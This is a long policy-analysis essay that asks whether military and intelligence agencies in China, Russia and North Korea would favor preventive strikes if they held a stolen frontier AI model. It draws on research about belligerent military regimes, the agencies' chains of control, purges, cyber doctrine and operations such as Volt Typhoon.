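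Later researchers also found military dictatorships more prone to conflict than civilian ones, but they disagreed about the reason. Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006) argued that military rulers usually lack a strong ruling party to keep them in power, so they start conflicts abroad to rally support. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) pointed out that military dictators who lose office are often imprisoned or killed. Rulers who fear this are reluctant to make concessions that might look weak, which makes war more likely. Jessica Weeks (2012) came closest to Sagan, arguing that officers' training leads them to see the status quo as threatening and force as necessary and effective.

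Which explanation is right affects whether the finding extends to officers who do not govern. The first two explanations are about rulers who fear losing power, so only Weeks's applies to a general who advises a secure civilian government.

Weeks also separated two questions that "military dictatorship" combines: whether the ruler is a soldier, and whether anyone in the ruling group can punish the ruler for a foreign policy disaster. This gives four kinds of dictatorship. She ranked them from most to least belligerent:

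- **Strongman:** a soldier with personal power.
- **Boss:** a civilian with personal power, only slightly less belligerent than a strongman.
- **Junta:** a group of officers who can restrain one another.
- **Machine:** a civilian party whose leaders can restrain one another, and much the most peaceful of the four.

In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson (2016) tried to distinguish between explanations for why military rulers fight by measuring how long leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999 waited before starting their first dispute. If military rulers fight to distract the public or because they fear for their lives, a new ruler should want to settle in first. If they fight because they believe in force, they should start early. Only military rulers were significantly quicker than the comparison group, and strongmen were the quickest. General Leopoldo Galtieri, for example, invaded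 the Falkland Islands less than four months after taking over Argentina's junta in December 1981.

They also found that researchers do not agree on which governments count as military. Where their data overlap, Weeks counts 105 leaders of juntas and Lai and Slater count 50, but only 16 appear on both lists. The lists match better when juntas and strongmen are combined, with 121 leaders appearing on both, out of totals of 165 and 185. Any finding about juntas in particular could depend on whose list a researcher uses.

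Galtieri's invasion was also an attempt to settle an old territorial dispute, which suggests a different explanation. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, argues that lasting territorial disputes lead to both military rule and war. A country in such a dispute builds a large army and gives its commanders money and autonomy, which makes it easier for them to seize power. The country is also more likely to fight, whoever governs it. Kim shows that collective military rule is more likely to emerge and last in countries with territorial rivals.

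Kim then compared almost 850,000 observations, each covering one country's behavior toward another in one year. The table converts some of the results into odds of starting a dispute, with a democracy's odds set at 1. All three columns adjust for power, alliances, trade and whether the countries are neighbors. The last column also adjusts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, since some pairs quarrel more than others for reasons nobody has measured.

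| Type of government | Ignoring rivalries | Adjusting for territorial rivalries | Also allowing for differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Machine | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| Strongman | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.64 |
| Boss | 2.54 | 2.74 | 3.35 |

In the first column, a junta's odds are about 46 percent higher than a party machine's, and the difference is statistically significant. Adjusting for territorial rivalries cuts the difference to about 26 percent, which could easily be due to chance. After allowing for differences between pairs, party machines look slightly more aggressive than juntas, with or without the adjustment for rivalries.

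Kim's adjustment for rivalries might remove too much. Armies have an interest in keeping border disputes alive because the disputes justify their budgets. If armies do this, rivalry is partly a result of military rule, and controlling for it hides some of the harm that military rule causes. Kim shows that juntas start more disputes than party machines only when territory is at stake. This counts against a general taste for violence, but an army that kept border disputes going to protect its budget would produce the same pattern.

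Pakistan's attack on Kashmir in 1965 fits both Sagan's theory and Kim's, because Pakistan had a military ruler and a territorial dispute with a larger neighbor.

Counts of wars alone can't show whether military governments are more aggressive, because a more common type of government would start more wars even if it were no more aggressive. Mukhametov (2026), in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, classified the governments that started 38 wars between 1946 and 2007. Under one classification, military dictatorships started 26 percent of the wars and civilian dictatorships 36 percent. Under another, military regimes started 16 percent, fewer than either party-based or personalist governments. Mukhametov concludes that military rule is not the most aggressive kind of autocracy, but ranking the types would require dividing each count by the number of years that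 such governments were in power.

A recent study closer to Sagan's subject, Asghar's *Nuclear weapons and interstate conflict behavior* (2025), finds that nuclear weapons embolden states to start conflicts, but that whether states become more belligerent depends on how far civilians control policy. An earlier conference version with the same title stated that nuclear weapons combined with high military influence make a state more likely to start conflicts. Few countries have ever had nuclear weapons, and fewer have also had a politically powerful army, so much of this result must depend on a handful of governments, most obviously Pakistan's.

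Specialists still disagree. Two recent articles in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* address the question. Kiyani and Pickering's *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) describes the findings from cross-national studies as mixed, and *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) treats the effect of military service on politicians as a central puzzle in the field.

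The third claim, then, rests on a correlation that several researchers have found but whose cause is disputed. The finding that civilian dictators with personal power are dangerous is more dependable. Weeks ranks them just behind strongmen, and in Kim's main comparisons they are the most aggressive. When Kim splits disputes by subject, though, they stand out only in those not about territory. Civilian control in Sagan's sense would not help much under such a ruler, because the ruler is the one who wants to fight.

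### Do officers favor preventive war in particular?

None of these studies separates preventive attacks from other kinds, so the evidence on Sagan's central claim comes from individual cases. The Cold War record supports the claim fairly well, at least for the US Air Force. In the later cases, officers disagreed with one another, and some of the most determined advocates of attacking were civilians.

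In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Prime Minister Menachem Begin pushed hardest for the attack. The heads of military intelligence and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, opposed it, but the military chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, supported it. Begin was a civilian, but he had led an armed underground movement against British rule in Palestine, and Horowitz and Stam found that former rebels are among the leaders most likely to start disputes.

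Around 2010 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defense Minister Ehud Barak favored preparing to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of Mossad, Meir Dagan, were opposed, and Dagan publicly attacked the idea after leaving office. But Barak had been chief of staff himself, and Netanyahu had served under him in a commando unit, so this was not a dispute between hawkish civilians and dovish soldiers.

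One Israeli chief of staff backed the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and another resisted attacking Iran in 2010, so the job does not explain their advice. The difference in military prospects explains it better. Osirak was a single reactor above ground, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Iran's nuclear program was spread over several sites, one of them deep inside a mountain, so an attack would have achieved less. Israel would also have faced heavier retaliation, because Iran's ally Hezbollah had thousands of rockets in Lebanon.

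By June 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defenses. Israeli commanders now supported an attack, and Netanyahu ordered it. The United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. Press reports at the time described General Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, as one of the more hawkish advisers. Israel called its attack preemptive, but "preventive" seems more accurate, because American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

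The Israeli cases suggest that officers base their advice on whether they think an attack will work. That is different from wanting preventive war, and in 2010 it led Israeli officers to urge restraint. But it also fits Sagan's view that officers judge a war by military standards. Officers who do so stop objecting once the military obstacles are gone, whereas Eisenhower objected mainly because of what would come after a victory.

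The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits Sagan's theory less well. It was a preventive war by the usual definition, since Iraq was not about to attack, although the Bush administration spoke of preemption. Feaver and Gelpi (2011), in *Choosing your battles*, describe top officers as apparently reluctant and the most hawkish people in government as civilians who had never served. Sagan expected officers to leave the aftermath of a war to politicians, but shortly before the invasion the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that occupying Iraq could take several hundred thousand troops. The Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly rejected his estimate.

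Veterans in the Senate were no more cautious than their colleagues. The Nation reports that 31 of the 38 veterans (82 percent) voted to authorize the war. The total vote was 77 to 23, so 46 of the other 62 senators (74 percent) also voted for it. The difference is small and may have more to do with party than with service.

Elected civilians made the decision in all of these cases. Sagan's theory predicts the most trouble in countries where they don't, and recent history offers few open debates in such countries. The opponents in these cases were also much weaker, while the American generals of the early 1950s faced a rival that would soon be able to destroy their country. Officers might be skeptical about bombing a small state's nuclear program and still favor a war to stop a great power from catching up.

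Accounts differ on what General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised before the 2026 strikes on Iran. In Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks*, published that February, two sources said he had warned President Trump and other officials of significant risks, above all of getting caught in a long war. One source called Caine a "reluctant warrior" on Iran. Another said he was realistic about the chances of success rather than skeptical, and a senior official denied that he had expressed skepticism. Trump wrote that Caine would like to avoid war but believed this one would be "something easily won". He added that Caine had never spoken against attacking Iran.

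Both accounts could be partly right, since an adviser can expect to win a war and still warn about the losses. Neither account describes Caine as pressing for an attack. Axios names Netanyahu and Senator Lindsey Graham as advocates, while Vice President Vance raised concerns and two of Trump's envoys asked for more time to negotiate. Caine had fully supported the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the sources said Caine saw higher stakes and a greater risk of American casualties in Iran.

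A senior official defended the process to Axios by saying that everyone had a job to do and that "Caine isn't worrying about diplomatic fallout." Sagan had listed this division of labor among his reasons for expecting officers to favor preventive war. But according to the sources, it did not have that effect on Caine, who was worried about how the war would end.

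## Which agencies would run a stolen frontier model, and who controls them?

In North Korea, soldiers would probably run a stolen model, but in China and Russia, civilian spies or company engineers are at least as likely as soldiers to run it. No government has published a plan for using stolen weights, so these judgments rest on what each organization already does and owns.

| Agency | Part of the armed forces? | Whom it answers to |
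|---|---|---|
| China: Cyberspace Force and Information Support Force | Yes | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping |
| China: Ministry of State Security | No | Communist Party leadership; formally also the cabinet |
| Russia: GRU (military intelligence) | Yes | General Staff, and through it Vladimir Putin |
| Russia: SVR (foreign intelligence) | No | Putin |
| Russia: FSB (internal security) | No | Putin |
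| North Korea: Reconnaissance General Bureau | Yes | Kim Jong Un |

The middle column is tidier than reality. SVR and FSB officers hold military ranks, for example, although neither service belongs to the army.

### Who could actually run it

Stealing a model does not provide the chips needed to run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend on both the capability of its models and its supply of chips.

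An agency would need very few chips to use a stolen model for espionage. Developers seldom publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 140-gigabyte chips has 1,120 gigabytes of memory, which leaves little room for the model's working data, so an agency might use two servers, or 16 chips. Any agency in the table could probably get that many, and they would be enough for a team of hackers. Running a thousand such installations, for large-scale research or for attacks on many targets at once, would take 16,000 chips.

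A military service has guarded sites, its own networks and a permanent mission to prepare for war. It is less likely to have staff who can run and retrain a frontier model, because people with those skills can usually earn far more at a company.

An intelligence agency is the most likely thief, and it could use the model for espionage under its existing authority. It would probably have less computing power than a large company. Keeping the theft secret would also make it hard to get help, since every engineer the agency brought in would learn about it.

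A technology company close to the state has the chips and engineers to run a stolen model, but no authority to attack anyone. It would also risk sanctions and losing foreign customers if the theft became public. If it already had a good model of its own, it might not think a stolen one was worth that risk.

A government could also combine these arrangements. An agency might keep control of the weights but use a company's engineers and machines to run the model. Sagan's account of units bargaining over their own interests fits that case well, because the spies, engineers and executives would all want different things from the model. His claims about military officers would matter only if officers decided what the model was used for.

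### China

In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled the military's space, cyber and communications work, and divided its duties among three new forces. The Cyberspace Force attacks and defends computer networks, so it has the most obvious use for a stolen model. The Information Support Force runs the networks and data systems that the rest of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) depends on, so it would be a natural host for the model. Both report directly to the Central Military Commission, which would presumably have to order any use of the model in a major attack.

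The Ministry of State Security conducts espionage abroad and counterintelligence at home. American prosecutors have repeatedly accused it of hacking foreign companies, often through contractors. Files leaked from one contractor, i-Soon, in February 2024 listed the ministry, the police and the PLA among its customers. The same contractors might therefore work on a stolen model whether the army or the ministry had it, but they would take instructions from whichever of the two did.

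Most of the relevant engineers work for companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also run large data centers, and Chinese developers already train strong models of their own. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, so a company could not easily refuse to host a model for the ministry. It might still delay, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and any chips the company gave up would leave it with fewer for its own research or paying customers.

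In China, the Ministry of State Security seems most likely to get a stolen model first, because stealing foreign technology is already part of its work. It would probably need a company's help to use the model for anything larger than espionage. The army might get a copy later, since copying a model takes almost no effort, but the ministry could also keep the model to itself to protect its source or its standing with Xi Jinping.

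### Russia and North Korea

All three Russian services have hacked foreign targets, and they compete with one another. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found two groups of Russian hackers in the US Democratic National Committee's network. American officials later linked one to the GRU and the other to the SVR. CrowdStrike saw no sign that either group knew about the other. If the services targeted an AI developer in the same way, two of them could each end up with a stolen model without having told the other.

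None of the three is known for large-scale AI computing. Russia's main AI developers are Yandex, a technology company, and Sberbank, a bank in which the state owns just over half the shares. A Russian service could run a few copies itself for espionage, but it would probably need one of those companies to run more.

North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau belongs to the armed forces and carries out much of the country's espionage and hacking. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so the country has skilled hackers and money for hardware. It has no company comparable to Alibaba or even Yandex, so the hackers would have to run the model themselves, on chips bought despite sanctions or on computers abroad.

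The bureau is the clearest case of a military agency that might run a stolen model, but its hackers may not think like the officers Sagan studied. They spend their careers stealing money and secrets, and are trained differently from bomber commanders. The GRU and the PLA's Cyberspace Force are more like the military organizations Sagan studied, because they prepare to support armies in war.

### What states are known to have acquired

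In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The document they issued together, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

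According to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data.

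The advisory is more cautious about the Chinese state. It says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but does not say that an agency ordered the work or received the results. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, distill models. The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate. They object to the scale, and to companies evading restrictions and breaking the developers' terms of use.

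Distillation gives a company much less than the weights would. The company has to pay to train its own model, which learns to imitate the answers the company has collected and may not learn abilities that those answers never displayed. The company also needs continued access to the original model, which gives the developer a chance to interfere. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A developer cannot change or withdraw a stolen copy, which may also be of an unreleased model that outsiders cannot distill.

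The two methods also give different organizations control of the model. A company that distills a model keeps the result and can sell it. If an intelligence agency steals the weights, it decides which company or military unit gets them, if any. Evidence about distillation therefore shows a lot about what Chinese companies want and can do, but little about who would control a stolen model.

Armed forces can also get models without stealing them, because some developers publish the weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, into a tool for military intelligence work.

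In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with companies in China. A theft of model weights might never become public, because copying leaves the original in place, the thief wants to keep its access secret, and the developer may not want its customers to know. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights.

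### Party control and personal rule

All of these agencies answer to a political leader, and Xi is a civilian. But Sagan, in his book with Waltz, set a stricter condition, "a checks-and-balances system of strong civilian control". A leader needs the power to refuse the generals and advice from people the generals do not control. Eisenhower had both, and his State Department officials could object to Project Control without fear of arrest.

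Xi can refuse his generals. The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and the party commands it through the Central Military Commission. The state has a commission with the same name and members, but the party's commission holds the real power.

The commission once had seven members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In January 2026 the authorities began investigating two of those who remained: Zhang Youxia, its vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. In August the legislature's standing committee removed both from the state commission, leaving only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin.

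The Politburo, the party's top governing body, expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party and the armed forces on September 21. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) also lists dereliction of duty among the charges. Xinhua's official announcement, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), says that the Politburo approved reports on the two cases from the Central Military Commission. By then the commission's only active members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who also helps run the military's internal discipline. Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October.

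The same party meeting removed 34 members and alternates from the Central Committee, which elects the Politburo. *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026), in Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), lists 16 people from the armed forces among those removed. One was Li Wei, the first political commissar of the Information Support Force. A commissar represents the party in a unit's command, so the purge removed an official who was supposed to keep a likely holder of a stolen model loyal to the party.

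The total is probably much higher. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, that the party has probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which is fiercely hostile to the party, but the estimate comes from the institute.

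After these purges, it is hard to imagine a Chinese general pushing Xi into a war he did not want, or telling him that a plan he liked was bad. Wu cites analysts who say the party's discipline campaign now also targets officials who underperform. An officer whose stolen model had malfunctioned would therefore have a strong reason to hide the malfunction. Some of the purged commanders may have been corrupt, in which case their replacements could run the forces better. But the replacements would still know that generals who lose Xi's trust can be purged.

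China is still formally what Jessica Weeks calls a "machine", the most peaceful of her four kinds of dictatorship, because the Politburo and the Central Committee approved the purges. But it is doubtful that either could have refused. The more Xi's colleagues depend on him, the closer he comes to what Weeks calls a "boss", a far more belligerent type, and the less reassuring party control becomes.

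Putin's control is more openly personal. At a televised meeting three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he pressed Sergei Naryshkin, the director of the SVR, to say plainly whether he supported recognizing two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed making them part of Russia, and Putin had to correct him. An intelligence chief in that position is not much of a check on the president. The FSB watches the armed forces, but mainly for spies and disloyalty, and it also answers to Putin.

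A state-linked company can also escape control, as happened in Russia with the Wagner Group, a private military company that the state financed and used in Ukraine. In June 2023 its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned his troops toward Moscow in a dispute with the military leadership. A software company with a stolen model could not mount an armed revolt, but the ruler would still depend on its owner's loyalty.

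In North Korea, Kim had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, one of the country's most powerful officials, executed in 2013. No court, legislature or newspaper there can challenge Kim's decisions, so nobody could stop him if he favored an attack. If he favored restraint, the bureau would almost certainly obey, provided he knew what it was doing.

Rulers like these might worry about the agency that holds the model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. Present models are not that powerful, but a ruler who fears a coup might still not want only one agency to have the best model. The ruler could give copies to rival agencies, which is much easier than dividing up a small nuclear arsenal. Sharing the model this way would make a coup harder, but it would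 also create more places where something could go wrong.

Sagan thought the United States should encourage civilian control of the military in new nuclear states, but he expected such efforts to work best "where they are least needed". He thought powerful armies would not give up their influence, and unpopular civilian rulers would not build a professional military that might overthrow them.

### How the United States assigns frontier AI

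American agencies get frontier models mainly by buying access from the companies that make them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, to buy from several suppliers, and to plan secure computing facilities. Agencies can also build their own systems where commercial ones are unsuitable. The developer can supply its customers with updates and expertise that a thief would not get.

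The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer can still decline to sell, but it would have little power over a model already in use.

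Opinions differ on how much oversight remains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum revoked some Biden administration restrictions. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Congress still controls the agencies' budgets, and the courts can rule on what the agencies do. Sagan had outside checks like these in mind, though secrecy can weaken them.

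The distinction between soldiers and spies is blurred in the United States too. Under the memorandum, the National Security Agency is to help protect AI companies and develop tests for high-security AI systems. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, traditionally led by a general or admiral.

On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The members named include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. All are civilians, so military officers would not dominate its advice. But the task force is part of the president's own administration, so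 it coordinates agencies more than it checks the president.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks of AI in three areas, including "model control and accountability".

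## Do those agencies favor striking first?

Preventive sabotage covertly damages a rival's program before it matures, whereas a state fights a preventive war openly. Espionage only copies information and leaves the rival's systems working. An agency can favor one of these and oppose another. Meir Dagan opposed bombing Iran's nuclear sites around 2010, when he was head of Mossad, but he had spent years directing covert sabotage of the same program.

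Public evidence suggests that civilian spy agencies mostly prefer to keep collecting intelligence, and that military cyber forces prepare attacks for a war that may never happen. Neither amounts to wanting a preventive war.

### Sagan's five reasons outside the army

The table applies Sagan's reasons to the three kinds of organization that might run a stolen model. The entries are inferences from each organization's job. Researchers have surveyed army officers about war, but apparently not the staff of these agencies.

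| Sagan's reason | Military cyber force | Civilian intelligence agency | Technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects war | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Has a narrow idea of success | Yes, military effect | Yes, information | Yes, revenue |
| Prefers the offensive | Yes | For breaking in, less for destroying | No |
| Plans one step at a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the aftermath to others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

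A military cyber force trains for war, and its budget depends on war looking possible. An intelligence agency's budget also depends on finding threats, so both could come to believe their own exaggerations. But the intelligence agency collects evidence about what rival leaders intend, so it is more likely to notice when they don't plan to fight.

Companies have different incentives. A firm like Alibaba would lose foreign customers and imported chips in a war. Hacking contractors sell to the state and gain from every new operation, so they have a reason to promote more hacking, though not necessarily a war. The NSA and its partners have linked three such contractors in China to a hacking campaign against telecommunications and other networks, and they describe the companies as suppliers to both the Ministry of State Security and the PLA.

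The second row matters most, because organizations with equally narrow goals can want opposite things. US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expects to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That total, which includes defensive missions, measures how busy the command is but gives little indication of whether the country is safer. An intelligence agency that judges itself by the secrets it collects will consider how an attack would affect its sources.

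### Why spies would rather keep listening

Hackers who want to attack a network effectively first have to get inside it, learn how it works and keep a way back in. The American military calls this operational preparation of the environment. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that a defender who discovers this preparation usually can't tell it from espionage, because the same access can serve both purposes.

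Attackers tend to lose their foothold in a network once they use it to attack. When a power station stops working, its operators look for the cause, and they may find the intruder and block its access. The National Academies add that some cyber weapons work only once or a few times.

American agencies ran into this problem in 2016, when Cyber Command set out to disrupt the communications of the Islamic State (ISIS). According to The Cipher Brief, the military wanted to disrupt the same computer networks that intelligence officers wanted to keep collecting from. One general leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so the same person has to weigh the two aims. In China, a serious dispute between the army and the Ministry of State Security might have to go to Xi.

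Spies therefore risk losing access in a strike, a loss that Sagan's bomber generals did not face. In the earlier inequality comparing striking with waiting, this loss is added to military losses. An adviser who ignored politics and put the chance of war at 0.6 favored a strike because it meant losing 25 to avoid a loss of 60. An intelligence chief with the same opinions would refuse if the attack would also destroy access worth more than 35.

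This restraint applies only when the attack would expose or destroy the agency's own access, so the agency might not object to bombing a site it learns nothing from. The restraint also weakens when the agency expects to lose its access anyway, for example because the target is about to replace old equipment.

A stolen frontier model could further weaken an agency's reluctance to use up its footholds. An agency will protect a foothold that took two years to build, but it may use one up more freely if a model can find a replacement within a week. But defenders will have models too, and if those close security holes faster than the stolen model finds them, the remaining footholds will become more valuable and an agency might worry that they won't last.

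### Why secrecy may make them bolder

Secrecy keeps out people who might find the flaws in a plan. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, expecting them to bring down Fidel Castro. The agency had not officially told its own analysts, who were best placed to judge whether Cubans would rise up. President Kennedy had also insisted on changes to make the American role easier to deny, including a different landing site. The invasion failed within three days, and hardly anyone believed the denials of American involvement.

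Attackers can deny responsibility more plausibly in cyberspace. The National Academies call most cyberattacks "inherently deniable" and note that a third party could use one to start a conflict between two others. An agency that expects to escape blame will also expect less retaliation, so an attack will seem less risky. If the agency is wrong, its government still faces the retaliation.

Leaders may also not know what they have approved. Hackers can turn access gained for spying into access for an attack without the target noticing. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine, the first of two that caused blackouts there, began as a spying operation. A president or party leader who authorized the spying might learn only in a crisis that the agency could also switch off a city's power.

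The target could make the same discovery in the same crisis, and its leaders might assume the worst and attack first. Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese writers recognize how hard it is to tell an attack from the preparations for one, but do not discuss how the confusion could lead to escalation. They found no evidence that China had carefully assessed this risk. American policymakers did recognize the risk, although Buchanan and Cunningham thought recent changes in US strategy might have increased it. Sagan would expect such silence from Chinese planners if they leave the consequences to somebody else, but China may keep its assessments secret.

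### What the doctrines say

Under its military strategy of "active defense", China promises not to attack unless attacked, but plans to fight offensively once a war begins. The Marine Corps Association's *China’s Active Defense Military Strategy* describes one part of this strategy, "forward-edge defense", in which Chinese forces attack an advancing invader from defensive positions.

The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential PLA text, urged forces to gain the initiative in information warfare by striking first. The 2013 and 2015 versions put more emphasis on defense, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy*, but the 2015 version still held that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war." Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* describes the PLA's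 "first strike" approach to cyber warfare as consistent.

Dean Cheng (2022), a specialist on the Chinese military, told a US congressional commission that the initiative matters so much to the PLA because the side that gathers and uses information faster can force its enemy to react.

Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns that PLA officers who write grandly about information warfare often speak only for themselves, and it treats *The Science of Military Strategy* as more authoritative. The quoted passages concern how to fight a war, not whether to start one because a rival is growing stronger, so at most they support preemption. But the difference between preemption and preventive war is smaller if the officers reading those passages already think that war is inevitable.

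Russian doctrine also stresses speed. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (McDermott and Bartles, 2022) traces the Russian idea that decisive operations in the first few days set the conditions for the rest of a war. *Information Operations in Russian Command and Control* (C2COE, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research center, explains that Russia regards information operations as a separate battlefield, active before conventional fighting starts and after it ends.

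Russia's early cyberattack in Ukraine achieved less than Russian doctrine would suggest. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the satellite company Viasat's network, which the Ukrainian military used. Jon Bateman judges that Russian cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly and did negligible damage afterward. Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment partly blames the secrecy of the invasion plan. That is plausible, because a good cyberattack takes months to prepare and hackers can't start preparing until they know about the invasion.

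The United States has the most permissive written policy for peacetime cyber operations. Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed "persistent engagement", the idea that rivals compete in cyberspace constantly and American forces should too. A related policy, "defend forward", means confronting hackers close to where they operate, often on foreign networks, before they reach American ones. Katie Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior cyber official, told Congress that American forces must operate in cyberspace every day.

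The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* interprets the White House strategy of March 2026 as making offensive operations a routine tool of statecraft, continuing a trend. Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief* that Sutton said the Pentagon gets far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out. Defense One (2026) reports that officials expected a new Pentagon strategy to emphasize giving regional commanders cyber options and using AI throughout the cyber force.

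Scholars disagree about whether this is a bias. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen called it a "dangerous myth" that offense is an easy and effective way to stop hacking. They saw cyberspace as a place where spies patiently build access, and worried that American policy had begun to favor "the soldier over the spy". Their complaint resembles Van Evera's about European armies before 1914.

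Fischerkeller and Harknett defend the policy in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*. They argue that people who fear escalation concentrate on rare attacks that could kill people or destroy property, and overlook the constant competition below that level. Rivals, they say, tacitly agree to keep most of their operations below it. If they are right, a commander can take the offensive every day without moving closer to war. But because the agreement is only tacit, a new capability such as a stolen model could make each side less sure what the other will tolerate.

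### What the agencies have done

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States. According to CISA's early 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the hackers usually enter through a router, firewall or similar device, steal administrators' passwords, and then use the network's own tools so that their activity looks normal.

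After that they do very little. They return repeatedly to the same organizations, partly to keep their stolen passwords current, and had kept some of their access for at least five years. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The targets and behavior don't fit ordinary espionage, so the American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with only medium confidence.

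Volt Typhoon has kept operating since it was exposed. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on new research tracing a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks.

Volt Typhoon may also serve as a threat. SecurityWeek summarizes a Wall Street Journal account of a secret December 2024 meeting in Geneva where Chinese officials made indirect remarks that the Americans took as an admission. The Americans thought the purpose was to scare the United States away from defending Taiwan. If so, the access was partly a deterrent, and China could benefit from it without using it.

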